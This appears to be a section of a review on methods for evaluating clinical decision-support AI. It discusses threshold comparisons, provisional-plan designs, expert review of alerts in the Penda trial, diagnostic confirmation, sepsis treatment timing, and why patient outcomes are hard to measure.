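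If researchers can't randomise, they can compare patients just above and just below the risk score that triggers an alert, since the two groups should be in similar health. The same review describes a study by Gallo and colleagues in which an alert prompted a meeting between nurse and physician. Among patients near the threshold, the alert and meeting together reduced escalations in care by 10.4 percentage points. The result applies only to those patients, and the study can't separate the effect of the alert from that of the meeting.

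### Recording a provisional plan first

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used the before-and-after design in two Nigerian clinics. Community health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a plan for each, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. They changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases and the prescriptions in 54%. The study had no comparison group that revised its plans without feedback, so some of these changes may have come only from taking a second look.

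The health workers followed 34% of the model's recommendations. To judge whether they chose well, the researchers compared the health workers' plans with those of a physician who examined the same patients. By this standard the health workers were barely selective, following 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away.

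The physician treated every patient, and nobody carried out the health workers' plans. This protected patients, but each patient needed two consultations, and the health workers knew their decisions had no consequences. A cheaper option in routine care is to have the software save the clinician's draft orders before it displays any advice.

The study also suggests caution about reviews based only on notes. For 59 selected patients, academic doctors who read the notes found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower with AI feedback. The physicians who had examined those patients found a drop of only about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The academic doctors had more training, but the physicians knew things about the patients that the notes may have left out.

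### Reviewing a sample of responses

Experts can review clinicians' responses to advice and judge whether they were justified. In the randomised Penda trial, a panel of family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The acceptance rate is therefore 19.5%, or 76.8% if partial adoption counts.

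The panel judged the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians had refused the advice outright in 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions they had followed some or all of it. A review limited to outright refusals would have missed these.

Reviewing accepted advice can also reveal harm. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu et al., 2026) examined 1,469 records from Penda's clinics in 2024. In 115 visits, the AI made an actively harmful recommendation, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes, even though clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits.

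These reviews don't slow down the clinic, but they take a lot of expert time and come too late to help the patients concerned. Reviewers who see the AI's advice may also tend to agree with it.

### Diagnostic alerts and treatment orders

For a diagnostic alert, the natural measure is whether later tests confirm the disease. Researchers should test patients whether or not the clinician followed the advice, because otherwise they will miss disease in patients whose clinicians dismissed it. Abaluck and colleagues offered laboratory tests to patients with relevant symptoms, whatever the health worker had planned. After the AI's feedback, health workers' plans included 27 more tests for anaemia, and one (4%) was positive. In the wider screening, about 11% were positive, so the advice had not directed the extra tests to the right patients.

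For a treatment order, researchers can measure how soon treatment starts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which a sepsis alert raised the share of patients with sepsis who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. An alert that led doctors to give everyone antibiotics sooner would improve this measure too, so researchers should also count antibiotics given to patients without sepsis.

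Researchers can also check whether clinicians later reverse the order. If a doctor stops an antibiotic after two days, the advice may have been poor, or the doctor may have sensibly treated a possible infection until the test results arrived.

Patient outcomes matter most, but they are the hardest to link to advice. In the randomised Penda trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. Failures included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI but was compatible with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. Hospital admissions and deaths were even rarer, and simulations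 suggested that detecting a modest difference in them could take more than 100,000 patients.
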